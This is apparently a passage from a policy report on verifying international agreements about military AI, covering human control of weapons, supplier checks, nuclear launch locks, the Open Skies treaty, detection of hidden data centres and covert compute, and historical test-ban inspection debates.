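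Researchers have not yet settled how well this would work. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a short guide from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), set out difficulties and possible solutions but did not propose a complete scheme. In 2024, Altmann wrote that researchers still needed to systematically study cheating and ways to counter it.

A dishonest state may not need to forge anything, because it could seat a real officer at the console and have her approve whatever the computer suggests. The British non-profit Article 36, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. Such a person is part of the process but has no meaningful control over it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence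 and Autonomous Weapons*, likewise argue that pressing the button without understanding the situation isn't substantive human control.

Honest officers can slip into this too. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* describes experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. In one, which used an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, participants showed this bias when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Civilian regulators have no settled test for the bias. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that "truly effective" oversight remains hard to define.

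Gubrud and Altmann respond by setting a high standard for what the officer must know and do. The commander must have enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. If there are several possible targets, the operator must deliberately select one and then act again to attack it. Taken literally, the standard also forbids relying on data that a machine has already processed. Few armies could meet that requirement, because modern sensor software usually processes an image before anyone sees it.

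Records can provide some evidence of judgment by showing how long an officer looked at each target and how often she refused one. A state could also plant false suggestions among the real ones, with the weapon disabled for those cases. It would commit beforehand to a list of the false ones so that it couldn't relabel them afterwards. An officer who rejected 45 of 50 false suggestions would have shown that she was checking them. The state could still cheat by warning its officers, and a rival could learn from the results how easily they were fooled. But unlike a film of someone pressing a button, the test would measure whether officers notice mistakes.

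### What an AI supplier can check

A company that supplies AI to its country's armed forces may be able to provide evidence of how they use it. Its contract may forbid the military from letting the model choose or attack targets, and the company may say that it checks for violations. How much it can check depends mainly on where the model runs.

If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to read the requests or have software search them for forbidden uses. If it runs on a classified network, the supplier may see nothing unless the military sends back records or gives some of the supplier's employees access. Once the model is inside a weapon, the supplier may know only which version it delivered.

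Even complete records of the requests sent to a model may not show how its answers were used. A request to find the vehicles in an aerial photograph looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer or another program will use it to aim a missile. To tell the difference, the company would have to know what happened after the model replied. The company would have much better evidence for a claim that it had never supplied a version of the model that could run on a drone.

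A rival state would give little weight to a company's assurance, even a sincere one. The company is subject to its own government's laws, may be legally unable to discuss classified work, and stands to lose money if the contract ends. A refusal to supply a model is more believable because the company gives something up by refusing. But it shows only what the company thought the military might do with that model, and the military can still use another supplier's model or build its own.

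Suppliers could provide stronger evidence by running the model in a secure enclave that signs each reply and letting a neutral body examine a sample of the records. The rival then wouldn't need to trust the supplier's own account, but the records would cover only the machines with such an enclave.

### The claim that no AI can launch a nuclear weapon

Sealed records are of little use for this claim. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so apart from tests and exercises there would be nothing to sample. Proof of an unauthorised launch would also come too late. The evidence has to come from the design of the launch system and cover every launcher.

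In some ways, launch systems suit verification better than drones do. Countries have hundreds of nuclear launchers, compared with potentially millions of drones, and missile silos don't move. The claim to be verified can also be narrow. A state could put its early-warning computers and planning software in quarantine zones, where inspectors would assume that AI was present, and open only the last part of the launch circuit to inspection. The inspectors would check that no signal could pass through that part unless people took certain physical steps.

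But a nuclear state would be extremely reluctant to show this circuit to a rival. An inspector who learned how a launch order travels might also learn how to block it, and fear of that could push the state to launch early in a crisis. The transparency-security tradeoff may therefore rule out even a very limited inspection of the circuit.

The host could reveal less if the two states designed a simple lock together. It would contain no processor, and the launch signal would pass through it only while two officers turned their keys. The host would install some copies and take the others apart, as physicists have proposed for warhead-testing equipment. This would reassure the host that the lock had no hidden switch to disable its missiles. Inspectors would still have to see the surrounding circuit, because the host could run a wire around the lock. For missiles on submarines, they would have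 to do this in port and trust that nothing changed at sea.

A working lock would also not cover AI's influence on the officers who turn the keys. An early-warning system that wrongly reported an attack could lead them to launch without violating the agreement. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that either government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. The experts, whose dialogue helps to inform official talks, urged both governments to prepare. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that their proposals build on the human-control principle that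 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping accepted in 2024, but the accident the experts describe could happen even if both countries kept to that principle.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more potential for cooperation than other areas of AI or nuclear policy. The centre has started a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. Political interest doesn't provide a way to check the claim, but it could support a modest start. Each government could state in writing which steps in its launch procedure require a person, and which of those steps it promises never to automate. The statement would prove little when it was made, but it would be specific enough for a defector or a leaked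 document to contradict it.

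## Looking for systems that were never declared

Inspectors can open a drone's firing system, or test a model in a sealed room, only if its owner has declared it. A state that meant to cheat would declare only the systems that follow the rules. A verifier has to search for any others without the state's help.

Governments have mostly relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's cooperation. The other side can't refuse them, but the evidence can be hard to share. A government that accuses a rival based on a satellite image may not want to publish the image, because it would show how good the satellite is. Countries without such satellites then have to take the accusation on trust. The Treaty on Open Skies offered its members photographs from cameras that all of them could check.

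### Surveillance flights by agreement

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another and observe any point on the other's territory, including areas that the host has closed to air traffic. A host therefore can't keep flights away from a base by leaving the base off a list of declared sites. Dwight Eisenhower suggested mutual surveillance flights in 1955, and governments signed the treaty in 1992. It came into force in 2002.

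Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights and may not make more flights than it accepts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's factsheet *Treaty on Open Skies* gives the original quotas as 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 each for countries such as Britain, France and Germany. No member may use more than half of another's quota, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus. While the United States and Russia both belonged to the treaty, its members made 1,517 flights, according to a statement coordinated by the European Leadership Network.

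The treaty limits how much detail the aircraft's sensors can record. Resolution, the smallest gap at which two objects still show up as separate, may be no finer than 30 centimetres for photographs and video, 50 centimetres for heat images and 3 metres for radar. At 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but learns little about how the tank works. Every sensor must be a type that all members can buy, and the aircraft may not record radio signals. The sensors have covers that open only from outside the aircraft, so the crew can't take pictures on the way in.

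All members may help certify a type of aircraft and its sensors before anyone uses it. The visitors give at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival and submit their route at least 24 hours before take-off. The host can propose changes to the route, but not ones that keep any part of its territory out of view. It may inspect the aircraft and have it fly over a ground target to check what the cameras can resolve. The host's monitors join the flight, with one at each sensor control station. If the host still distrusts the visitors' aircraft, it can supply its own, and the visitors send people to watch the sensors. Afterwards, the host receives a copy of everything the sensors collected, and other members can buy the images.

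The Wilson Quarterly (2021) credited this sharing with equalising access to intelligence, since a small country could get the same pictures as a large one. The sharing also helped to break the treaty. The United States left on 22 November 2020, mainly because Russia restricted flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad and Moscow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia then demanded written promises that the remaining members would not pass images of its territory to Washington. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. An AI agreement with many members would face the same difficulty, because any evidence it distributes could reach a member's allies outside the agreement.

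The treaty still has 32 members without the two powers, according to *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which hosts the treaty's meetings. Belarus remains a member but has no observation aircraft. It estimates that the two withdrawals cut the area the treaty covers by 80 percent, according to *MFA* (2025), from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. Germany took part in twelve multinational observation and training flights in 2025, according to a government report to the Bundestag, the German parliament. But the remaining flights are mostly practice among states with little to hide from one another. Almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and Graef notes that NATO members don't inspect each other.

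An AI agreement could borrow the idea of the certified camera, an instrument that both sides have examined and whose capabilities they have agreed to limit. A host can accept such an instrument because the host knows the most the other side could learn from it. A rough equivalent would be a meter that reported a data centre's electricity use once a day, which would show how busy the machines were without recording the second-by-second pattern of their work.

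The photographs themselves would be less useful, because software doesn't show up in them, though they could reveal the building that houses it.

### Finding a hidden data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into looking for hidden data centres and looking for unreported work in known ones. The report covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

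The search for a hidden data centre can begin at the chip factory. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. They record how many silicon wafers they process and how many finished chips pass testing, and their suppliers record how much high-speed memory they deliver. If a company reports making 100,000 chips but received enough memory for 130,000, it needs to explain the difference. The verifier can then take the total number of chips made and subtract those in declared data centres and those that owners can prove they scrapped. The remaining chips might be in hidden sites.

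If a country has 5 million AI chips, a counting error of 1 percent could miss 50,000 of them, enough for a very large data centre. Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to trace, because dealers may have resold them several times without keeping records. The count should become more accurate as old chips wear out and owners replace them with ones that the verifier has counted from the start.

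A large collection of chips also needs a building, electricity and cooling. A recent AI chip needs very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs its own substation, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling units, which take many months to build in the open. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which a satellite with a thermal camera may detect on the roof or at the cooling towers. A thermal image can therefore add to an ordinary photograph of the building by suggesting that it is in use.

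| AI chips at one site | Approximate power | Ordinary user of similar power | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | About 125,000 American homes | The construction, the power lines and the heat |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | A large factory | A busy industrial site with no obvious purpose |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | A hospital | Some extra cooling equipment |
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | A supermarket | Nothing |

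Smaller data centres are harder to identify from satellite images, though there is no exact size below which they can't be found. At around 10 megawatts, a verifier searching a large industrial country would have to rule out many factories, and even at 100 megawatts a cryptocurrency mine looks much like a data centre from above. Records from power companies could shorten the list, though the state under suspicion may control those companies. Satellites are therefore best at finding sites well above the few thousand chips that Baker and colleagues take as the lower end of large-scale computing. These researchers count satellite images among the less robust methods, which can supplement stronger ones.

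A suspicious image can still justify asking for a visit. If a state has spread its chips over dozens of small sites, they are harder to find because each site might pass for an office building. The verifier would then have to rely on the chip accounts to learn that any chips were missing.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for large-scale computing. They intend each layer to be enough on its own once fully developed, so a state that defeats one still has to get past the others. The table shows how each layer could make up for a failure in another.

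| Layer | How it works | Failure it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis. | The owner lies about what the chips did. | A supplier may have tampered with the chips, and owners may have to replace insecure ones. |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. | The chips' own records are false or missing. | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware. |
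| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and the like, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work. | The owner leaves work out of its declaration, and the chips and taps miss it. | Several technical problems remain unsolved. |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially. | The equipment misses a violation, or the site has no such equipment. | A small, loyal team may keep quiet. |
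| Interviews | The verifier questions employees and looks for inconsistencies. | People know of a violation but don't come forward. | Some people lie well. |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agents, hackers and intercepted communications. | The host refuses to cooperate. | Other countries can't easily check the findings. |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, all six would miss it in one case out of 64. But real layers would sometimes fail together. A government that staffed a secret project only with loyal officers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and an undeclared site would have no taps or meters. To find a hidden data centre, a verifier may have only the chip accounts and the three layers that depend on people and intelligence.

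Those three are also the closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues think the three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around the chip-based layer and the external devices until engineers have made much more progress. Engineers still have to work out, for example, how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and how to build tamper-resistant server enclosures. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the solutions are still theoretical.

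### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large data centre is difficult to run without many people knowing about it. Electricians, network engineers and the researchers who use the machines all see part of what goes on. A whistleblower programme would give them a confidential way to tell the verifier about a breach, and perhaps a reward or a safe place to live. Baker and colleagues want such programmes to be narrow and non-public. A government could hardly agree to let its engineers discuss military secrets freely, but it might accept a channel limited to breaches of one agreement.

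A violation is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 92 percent if 500 people know and about 10 percent if 20 do.

This arithmetic is probably too optimistic for a closed society, where people in a secret project watch one another and their families may suffer if they talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments understood its scale only after the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. By then it had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade. A report may also be false, because an employee may have a grudge or a rival's intelligence service may have sent him, so a tip alone isn't proof, though it is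 a reason to investigate.

Interviews reach people who would never volunteer information. The verifier might ask ten technicians separately which halls they worked in last month, who gave them their instructions and how many machines they repaired. All ten would have to give consistent answers to sustain a false story. Technicians would be less likely to answer honestly with a host-government official in the room, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on who may attend. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse the technology. A state that acquired a reliable lie detector for an arms agreement could also use it on dissidents.

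### Accounting for the work of a known data centre

Once a verifier knows about a data centre, it can check whether the declared work adds up to what the machines could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares a list of jobs that used 6.5 million and says the chips were idle or under repair for the other 700,000.

The verifier has to check both parts of this account. An owner could hide work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took, so trusted computers would repeat a sample of those jobs and time them. The verifier would also need evidence that the chips reported as idle were idle, because 700,000 chip-hours equals about 970 chips running for the whole month. Even repeating a job isn't conclusive if the owner designed the job to waste computation or counted the same calculation twice. Baker and colleagues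 list tests for such padding among the unsolved research problems.

Rerunning military jobs must not reveal them to a rival, so the trusted computers that rerun them would need the same joint protection as those used to test a secret model.

### Fingerprinting everything that goes in and out

A verifier could also monitor a cluster's connections to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fitting a device to every data cable that enters or leaves the cluster. The device sends the verifier only fingerprints of all the traffic, and the owner has to keep the data itself.

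Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to a sealed facility. Computers there rerun the declared jobs and check that they produced that traffic. The verifier never sees the contents. As with sealed records of attacks, checking about 3,000 fingerprints would very probably expose an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand.

In this design, each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's. This avoids the dispute that held up information barriers for warheads, where both sides had to trust the same machine. An optical splitter on the cable that carries the fingerprints to the verifier gives the owner an identical copy of the signal. The owner can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving, but can't alter what the verifier receives. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before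 seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues intend their device for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Nobody has built it yet, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. It would cover only the cables it was attached to, so it would not detect undeclared sites, and someone would still have to guard the site where it was installed against hidden radio links and people carrying out drives.

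The device is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of hidden work out of the cluster. It would not directly stop the work itself, so it suits some rules better than others. A newly trained model is usually a large file, so moving it out unnoticed would be difficult. But if a military used the cluster to choose targets, the result might be a few coordinates that would fit in a text message. Cankaya and colleagues also designed the system around commercial clusters that answer customers' questions, and a military cluster's traffic might look quite different.

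### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable is attractive because engineers can add it to an existing building and it doesn't rely on the owner's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an owner determined to cheat could run without pushing the meter's reading above what the declared work alone might have used. They assumed that the meter was accurate and that the declared work had really taken place.

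They express the answer as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the reading can't exclude, divided by the most work of the declared kind that the machine could have done in that time. If β were 0.1, the meter couldn't exclude hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity for declared work. On NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, the worst-case value was 1.16, even with the declared number format confirmed. Hidden work could therefore exceed the chip's entire capacity for declared work without the meter ruling it out. Many different workloads fit the same reading because calculations differ in how much energy they use. β can be greater than one because some kinds of calculation also run faster than others.

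The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that assumes the worst value for every unknown at once, and perhaps no real workload could reach it. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case for the A100s they tested lies between 0.41 and 1.16. That range is too wide for a meter to be convincing by itself.

Additional information lowers the limit considerably. If the verifier can repeat the declared work on very similar hardware and observe the speed and voltage of the owner's chip, β falls to 0.34. If the hidden work must also be one of two types of AI calculation that the researchers measured, β falls to 0.071. It falls to 0.059 if there is also a restriction on how much power the chip could have used for things other than calculation. Kimpson and colleagues stress that no verifier can yet observe a chip's speed as these figures require. Without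 that observation, repeating the declared work leaves β at about 1.

The table applies the bounds to a data centre with 10,000 A100s. Its last column shows how long the hidden work would take to reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the United States once required developers to report a model. These times are based on each chip performing 312 trillion operations a second, the A100's published peak for a common number format, so real training would take longer.

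| What the verifier has | β | Hidden work, as a number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meter and the confirmed number format | At most 1.16 | 11,600 | 11 months |
| The same (amount hidden in the experiment) | At least 0.41 | 4,100 | 2.5 years |
| Repeated work and a known operating speed as well | At most 0.34 | 3,400 | 3 years |
| Every added condition | At most 0.059 | 590 | 17 years |

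These are simple multiplications. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and have no formula for a whole building, where the owner could divide work among the machines in many ways. They took their readings from a counter inside the chip. A meter outside would also register cooling and other equipment, so the results would be less certain.

At a site with 10,000 chips, the strictest conditions leave room for the equivalent of 590, fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues want to oversee. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage would be 5,900. How much a verifier can tolerate depends on what the agreement forbids, but a fixed percentage becomes less reassuring as data centres grow. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a verifier should combine power readings with other measurements. For instance, an antenna beside the machines might detect how fast the chips are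 running.

### Models too small to find

These methods might detect the training of a very large model that could advise commanders or search an enemy's networks for flaws, but they would almost certainly miss a drone's image-recognition model. Baker and colleagues exclude smaller projects so that their scheme doesn't intrude on ordinary users.

Suppose that training a drone's model takes 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the old American reporting threshold. A single A100 chip working at a third of its peak speed would finish in a little over a day, using less power than an electric kettle. The chip could be in a university, a games studio or someone's spare room. Keeping accounts of chips would not help, because no verifier could track every chip in a country, and engineers could use gaming hardware instead.

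Overseeing large models might block one way of building small ones. Engineers can use a large model to label images or to teach a smaller model, and a verifier monitoring a military's large models might notice this. But the engineers could instead use a public model they had downloaded years earlier, which would leave nothing to notice in the military's data centres.

An army that wants to depend on autonomous drones has to test them, and thousands of drones are harder to hide than the AI model they carry. Satellites or surveillance aircraft might photograph a swarm over a test range, but the pictures would not show whether a person or software was choosing the targets.

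## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Every method of checking a rival's claim leaves some doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but analysts could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and settling a doubtful case might require a site visit. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections.

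### Three inspections or seven

No seismologist had worked out either number, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. The American demand did start from a rule, which was to inspect one in five of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, as the negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections, while the higher American estimate gave up to 20. Better instruments then reduced the number of unidentified events, and by late 1962 Dean was asking for eight to ten inspections. The figure fell to seven in February 1963, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides had agreed on how inspections would work, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

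A rough calculation shows what the two sides were arguing over. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), a note by the CIA's director, reports that William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year and thought intelligence might explain as many as half. Suppose 25 events remained, inspectors chose among them at random, and they always recognised a nuclear test. The table compares a single secret test with a series of six, roughly the number needed for a new type of bomb, according to the note.

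| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 percent | 58 percent |
| 7 | 28 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent | 97 percent |

Foster's staff likewise thought the Soviets could probably hide one or a few small tests, but not a meaningful series. Whether a 58 percent chance is enough depends on how much a secret test would matter and on what would happen without a treaty. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought national security required more testing, an objection that extra inspections would not have answered.

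A small quota can also discourage a country from using all its inspections. Dean told the Soviet negotiator that three inspections would in practice mean one, because the United States would never want to be left with none, and using one would start an argument over the other two. That April, according to the newspaper article *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western governments offered a pool of about 30 inspections over seven years. A pool would have let them use several in a suspicious year.

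Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer in July. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman found the same fear of exposure in interwar Britain.

### Who decides what is adequate

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) argues that judging a rival's compliance is a political problem in its own right. In Gallagher's account, states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable checks won't cost too much. Technical limits constrain the choice because instruments miss small explosions and raise some false alarms. Politicians decide how much risk to accept within those limits.

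People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can exploit the remaining doubt. Daley's example is a nuclear test inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Nobody knew how easily a state could build such a cavity and hide the work. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught.

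Even experts within one government can disagree about the same data. In 1987 American agencies had to judge whether Soviet underground nuclear tests had broken a treaty limit on their size. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on the question, reports in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the agencies split three to three. They disagreed about how to correct for the different rock at the American and Soviet test sites. Ronald Reagan broke the tie by declaring a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 supported the agencies that had found no likely violation, and the United States dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes the 1987 decision was political, though he worked for one of the agencies that turned out to be right. The episode supports Gallagher's view, but it also shows that a good enough measurement can settle such a dispute.

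### Detecting a violation in time

The best-known American standard for effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator. He told the Senate that verification is effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator any benefit. In 1992 the Secretary of State added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

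Under Nitze's test, a verifier must be able to detect a violation, confirm it and respond before the cheater benefits. Suppose a secret AI training run takes 90 days. If the verifier notices it on day 30 and needs 20 days to confirm it, 40 days remain to respond before the run ends. Daley points out that if the verifier finds the run only after its owner has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

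Weapons software leaves far less time to respond to a violation. A state with 10,000 drones that wait for an officer's approval might load software overnight that removes the wait. Even a verifier who noticed at once could not build new defences by morning. Because software is easy to copy, even one drone with the wrong version might count as militarily significant.

Governments could still meet Nitze's standard in some cases. They could prepare their response beforehand, for instance by keeping defences that would still work if the rival's drones became autonomous. They could also place limits on things that take a long time to change. If a missile silo has no data link to any AI system, and installing one would take a month of visible work, the verifier has up to a month to detect the work and respond.

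The standard fits accidents less well. If an AI system misreads a radar signal and sets off a nuclear crisis, the state that installed it gains nothing. A rule meant to prevent such accidents needs a limit on how often they may happen, and for nuclear launch the acceptable number is close to zero.

### What an alarm is worth

A check can be quite accurate and still produce alarms that are wrong half the time. Suppose that 5 percent of states cheat on an agreement, that a check catches 90 percent of cheats, and that 5 percent of honest states also set it off. The chance that an alarm is right is

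(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49 percent

This is because honest states far outnumber cheating ones. In 10,000 checks, the 500 on cheating states produce 450 alarms, and the 9,500 on honest states produce 475 false alarms. A clear result is much more informative, since it leaves only about a 0.6 percent chance of cheating. The table adds a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent of those of the first.

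| Result | Cheats | Honest states | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, alarm | 450 | 475 | 49 percent |
| One check, clear | 50 | 9,025 | 0.6 percent |
| Two checks, both alarm | 405 | 24 | 94 percent |
| Two checks, one alarm | 90 | 902 | 9 percent |
| Two checks, both clear | 5 | 8,574 | 0.06 percent |

The improvement disappears if the checks share a weakness. Suppose both cover only declared sites, and the 50 cheats that pass the first check are those working at undeclared sites. They will also pass the second, so two clear results will still leave about a 0.6 percent chance of cheating, ten times the figure in the table. False alarms can also coincide. If faulty cooling raises both power use and heat output enough to make a data centre seem busy, alarms from a power meter and a thermal camera may be little better than one alarm. A verifier therefore gains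 more from adding a mediocre check of a different kind than from duplicating a good one. This is one argument for keeping a power meter, even though its reading can be consistent with a lot of hidden work.

The same alarm will also persuade some governments and not others, even if they all calculate correctly, because they start with different estimates of how many states cheat. After a single alarm, a government that thought 1 percent of states cheated would put the chance that this state is cheating at 15 percent, while one that started at 30 percent would put it at 89 percent.

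A government should act when the chance of cheating exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from wrongly punishing an honest state and *M* is the harm from failing to respond to a cheat. If *M* is four times *F*, the threshold is 20 percent. One alarm would then justify a response, but one alarm combined with one clear result would not. Gallagher's political choice is largely a judgment about the sizes of *F* and *M*.

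For military AI, nobody yet has reliable figures to put into these formulas. If a monitor's designers tested it on cooperative owners, it may catch far fewer cheats than the designers expect.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He argues that software that is better at spotting undeclared runs would also be better at extracting secrets from the data that the agreement requires. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

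In Daley's account, these problems make one another worse. A state that fears such analysis will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. The verifier then asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear of spying.

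He proposes several remedies, which he expects to slow the cycle without stopping it:

- Designers should separate the answer about compliance from everything else the equipment could reveal, and let the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. Daley calls this filterability. They should also test how much leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.
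- Experts should test claims about possible evasion under conditions agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. For sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust could publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but keep the methods secret.
- Both countries should test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden.

The history of the test ban counts partly against Daley's argument. As seismology improved, the United States asked for fewer inspections rather than more, lowering its demand from as many as 20 to seven. But that improvement came largely from instruments that did not depend on Soviet cooperation, whereas Daley is mainly concerned with data that the inspected state has to hand over.

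The nuclear record that Baker reviewed is also more encouraging. All the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. When Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system. The doubt this raised led to more access for inspectors, as Daley would expect, but the agreement survived.

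Daley's argument is weakest where the verifier receives only a pass or fail, and he accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge proof can limit what its output reveals. His argument is stronger for continuous monitoring of data centres, which produces a long series of readings. Whether better AI narrows the room for agreement there depends on which it improves faster, detection or spying, and nobody has measured either.

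### Responding to an ambiguous result

Most compliance problems under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had mundane causes. The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, where the two countries could discuss complaints in private. Soviet crews had carried missiles on their launchers in nearly 200 transits, which the treaty did not allow, and they changed the practice after talks in the commission. In March 1990 Soviet officials blocked the X-ray machine at the Votkinsk factory for ten days, until the Americans changed their procedures. Hafemeister attributes most of the six violations on the American list to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and considers none of them militarily significant.

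Talks achieved much less when one side denied a serious charge. The United States repeatedly raised its suspicions about Russia's 9M729 missile from 2013 and called a meeting of the commission in 2016. The talks made little progress because Russia kept denying a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, with covers hiding everything except evidence of its range, such as the size of the fuel tank. This kind of exhibition is only possible if the accused country wants to clear its name.

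An agreement on military AI could set out in advance how to respond to a discrepancy. Suppose a data centre uses 8 percent more power in a week than its declared work explains. The verifier first asks why, and the host has two days to answer. Records that the host had committed to before the question arrived would be much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier repeats some of the declared work or visits the data centre. This second check should use a different method from the one that raised the alarm, so that the same fault doesn't mislead the verifier twice.

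If doubt remains, a neutral panel could review the evidence. Its members would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, or they might split as the American agencies did in 1987. They would also need exact records of what each side said. In late 1962 Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister discussed inspections informally, without an interpreter. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy accepting an "offer" of two to four inspections a year that Dean denied making, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

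Graduated responses let the verifier act when it is fairly sure but not certain. A 49 percent chance of cheating might justify an extra inspection, and a 94 percent chance might justify suspending trade privileges, one of the penalties Daley mentions. If the only penalty were to end the agreement, a government would probably tolerate a good deal of cheating before imposing it. The steps also have to be quick, because a three-month procedure can't stop a two-month training run.

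### Trying out the methods together

Scientists from rival countries tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions for twenty years before their governments agreed on a complete ban. A disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, according to a Conference on Disarmament progress report (1991). The members studied how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. They also ran large trials, and *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) covers these as part of the history of the test ban. By the time governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the group had tested much of the seismic system the treaty needed.

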